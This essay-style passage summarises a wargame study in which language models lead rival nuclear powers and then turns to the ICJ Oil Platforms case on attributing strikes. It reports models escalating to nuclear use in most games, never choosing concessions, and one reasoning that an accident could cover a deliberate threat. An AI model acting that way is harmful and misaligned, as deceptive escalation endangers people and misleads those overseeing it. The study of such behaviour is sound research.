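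*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave when they make the decisions in a crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The player learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the more severe action.

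At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached a given level, as a share of the games it played.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose strategic nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lower step, which the accident rule then raised. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these two outcomes as choices, but the main text contradicts them. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

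GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. That is worrying if the reason for using such an adviser is that leaders have only minutes to decide. However, the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain some of the difference.

Payne found accidents in 86 percent of the games. They resemble the BrahMos launch, which India knew was a mistake while Pakistan saw only a missile. One player reasoned that its own accident, which the opponent could not recognise as one, might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A real government might be tempted to do the same, which is another reason to doubt explanations given over a hotline.

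The simulation cannot show whether a model would blame the wrong country, because each game had only two players and both always knew who had acted. It also had no human players for comparison, and 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The models were playing to win, and Payne expected newer versions to replace them soon. He writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

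A more direct test would be to give a model only the reports available in the first hours after a disputed strike, then have it name who was responsible and rate its confidence. Well-known cases would be poor tests because their outcomes may be in the model's training data. Researchers would need new or invented incidents, including accidents and strikes made with another party's weapons.

### The legal test: Oil Platforms

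The International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003) began with a disputed missile strike. On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, near a Kuwaiti oil terminal, injuring six crew members. The United States blamed Iran, and three days later its navy destroyed one Iranian oil platform and severely damaged another. The United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence.

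Sixteen years after the retaliation, the International Court of Justice found the evidence against Iran insufficient, but it did not decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile. Because the United States had used force, it had to prove that Iran had attacked it.

Its evidence had gaps that recur in later disputes:

- It had no fragments of the missile. Wreckage from similar strikes suggested a Chinese-made Silkworm fired from land, but the Court called this "suggestive, but no more".
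- The satellite pictures were not clear enough to establish that Iran had missile equipment in the area the United States named.
- A Kuwaiti officer testified that he had seen the missile pass overhead. He gave his statement ten years later and had seen neither the launch nor the impact. The English version gave the missile's bearing, but the Arabic one did not.
- The two sides disagreed about whether a Silkworm could fly a curved or angled path, in which case even a correct bearing might not have led back to the launcher.

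The second half of the case was a closer call. On 14 April 1988 an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, struck a mine in the Gulf, and four days later the United States attacked more platforms. Searchers had found mines nearby whose serial numbers matched Iranian ones. The International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because both Iran and Iraq were laying mines. With a weapon-type trigger, the serial numbers would have been enough to set off retaliation.

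The judges did not state the required confidence as a percentage. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three different standards in the Court's decisions. In an opinion quoted in *Annexe 4* (2015), a legal paper on proof, Judge Rosalyn Higgins saw general agreement that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence. Similarly, in the threshold formula, *p* has to rise as the harm of a mistake grows.

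Even with correct attribution, the United States had to show that its response was necessary and proportionate, and the Court allowed it no "measure of discretion" in judging necessity. Washington had complained to Iran about mines and attacks on ships but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that destroying them had not been necessary. American forces had also attacked the second platform in 1987 as a "target of opportunity" that was not in the original plan. A machine limited to a list of approved targets would not have attacked it, and the machine's logs would have been better evidence than someone's memory ten years later.

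*The Oil Platforms Case*, a legal study, argues that the Court's judgment handled the law of self-defence inadequately. The Court also rejected Iran's claim for compensation, on separate grounds concerning trade between the two countries. The requirement of necessity is still a serious obstacle to automated retaliation, because it depends on the particular attack and the victim's other options, and a programmer fixes the response before either is known.
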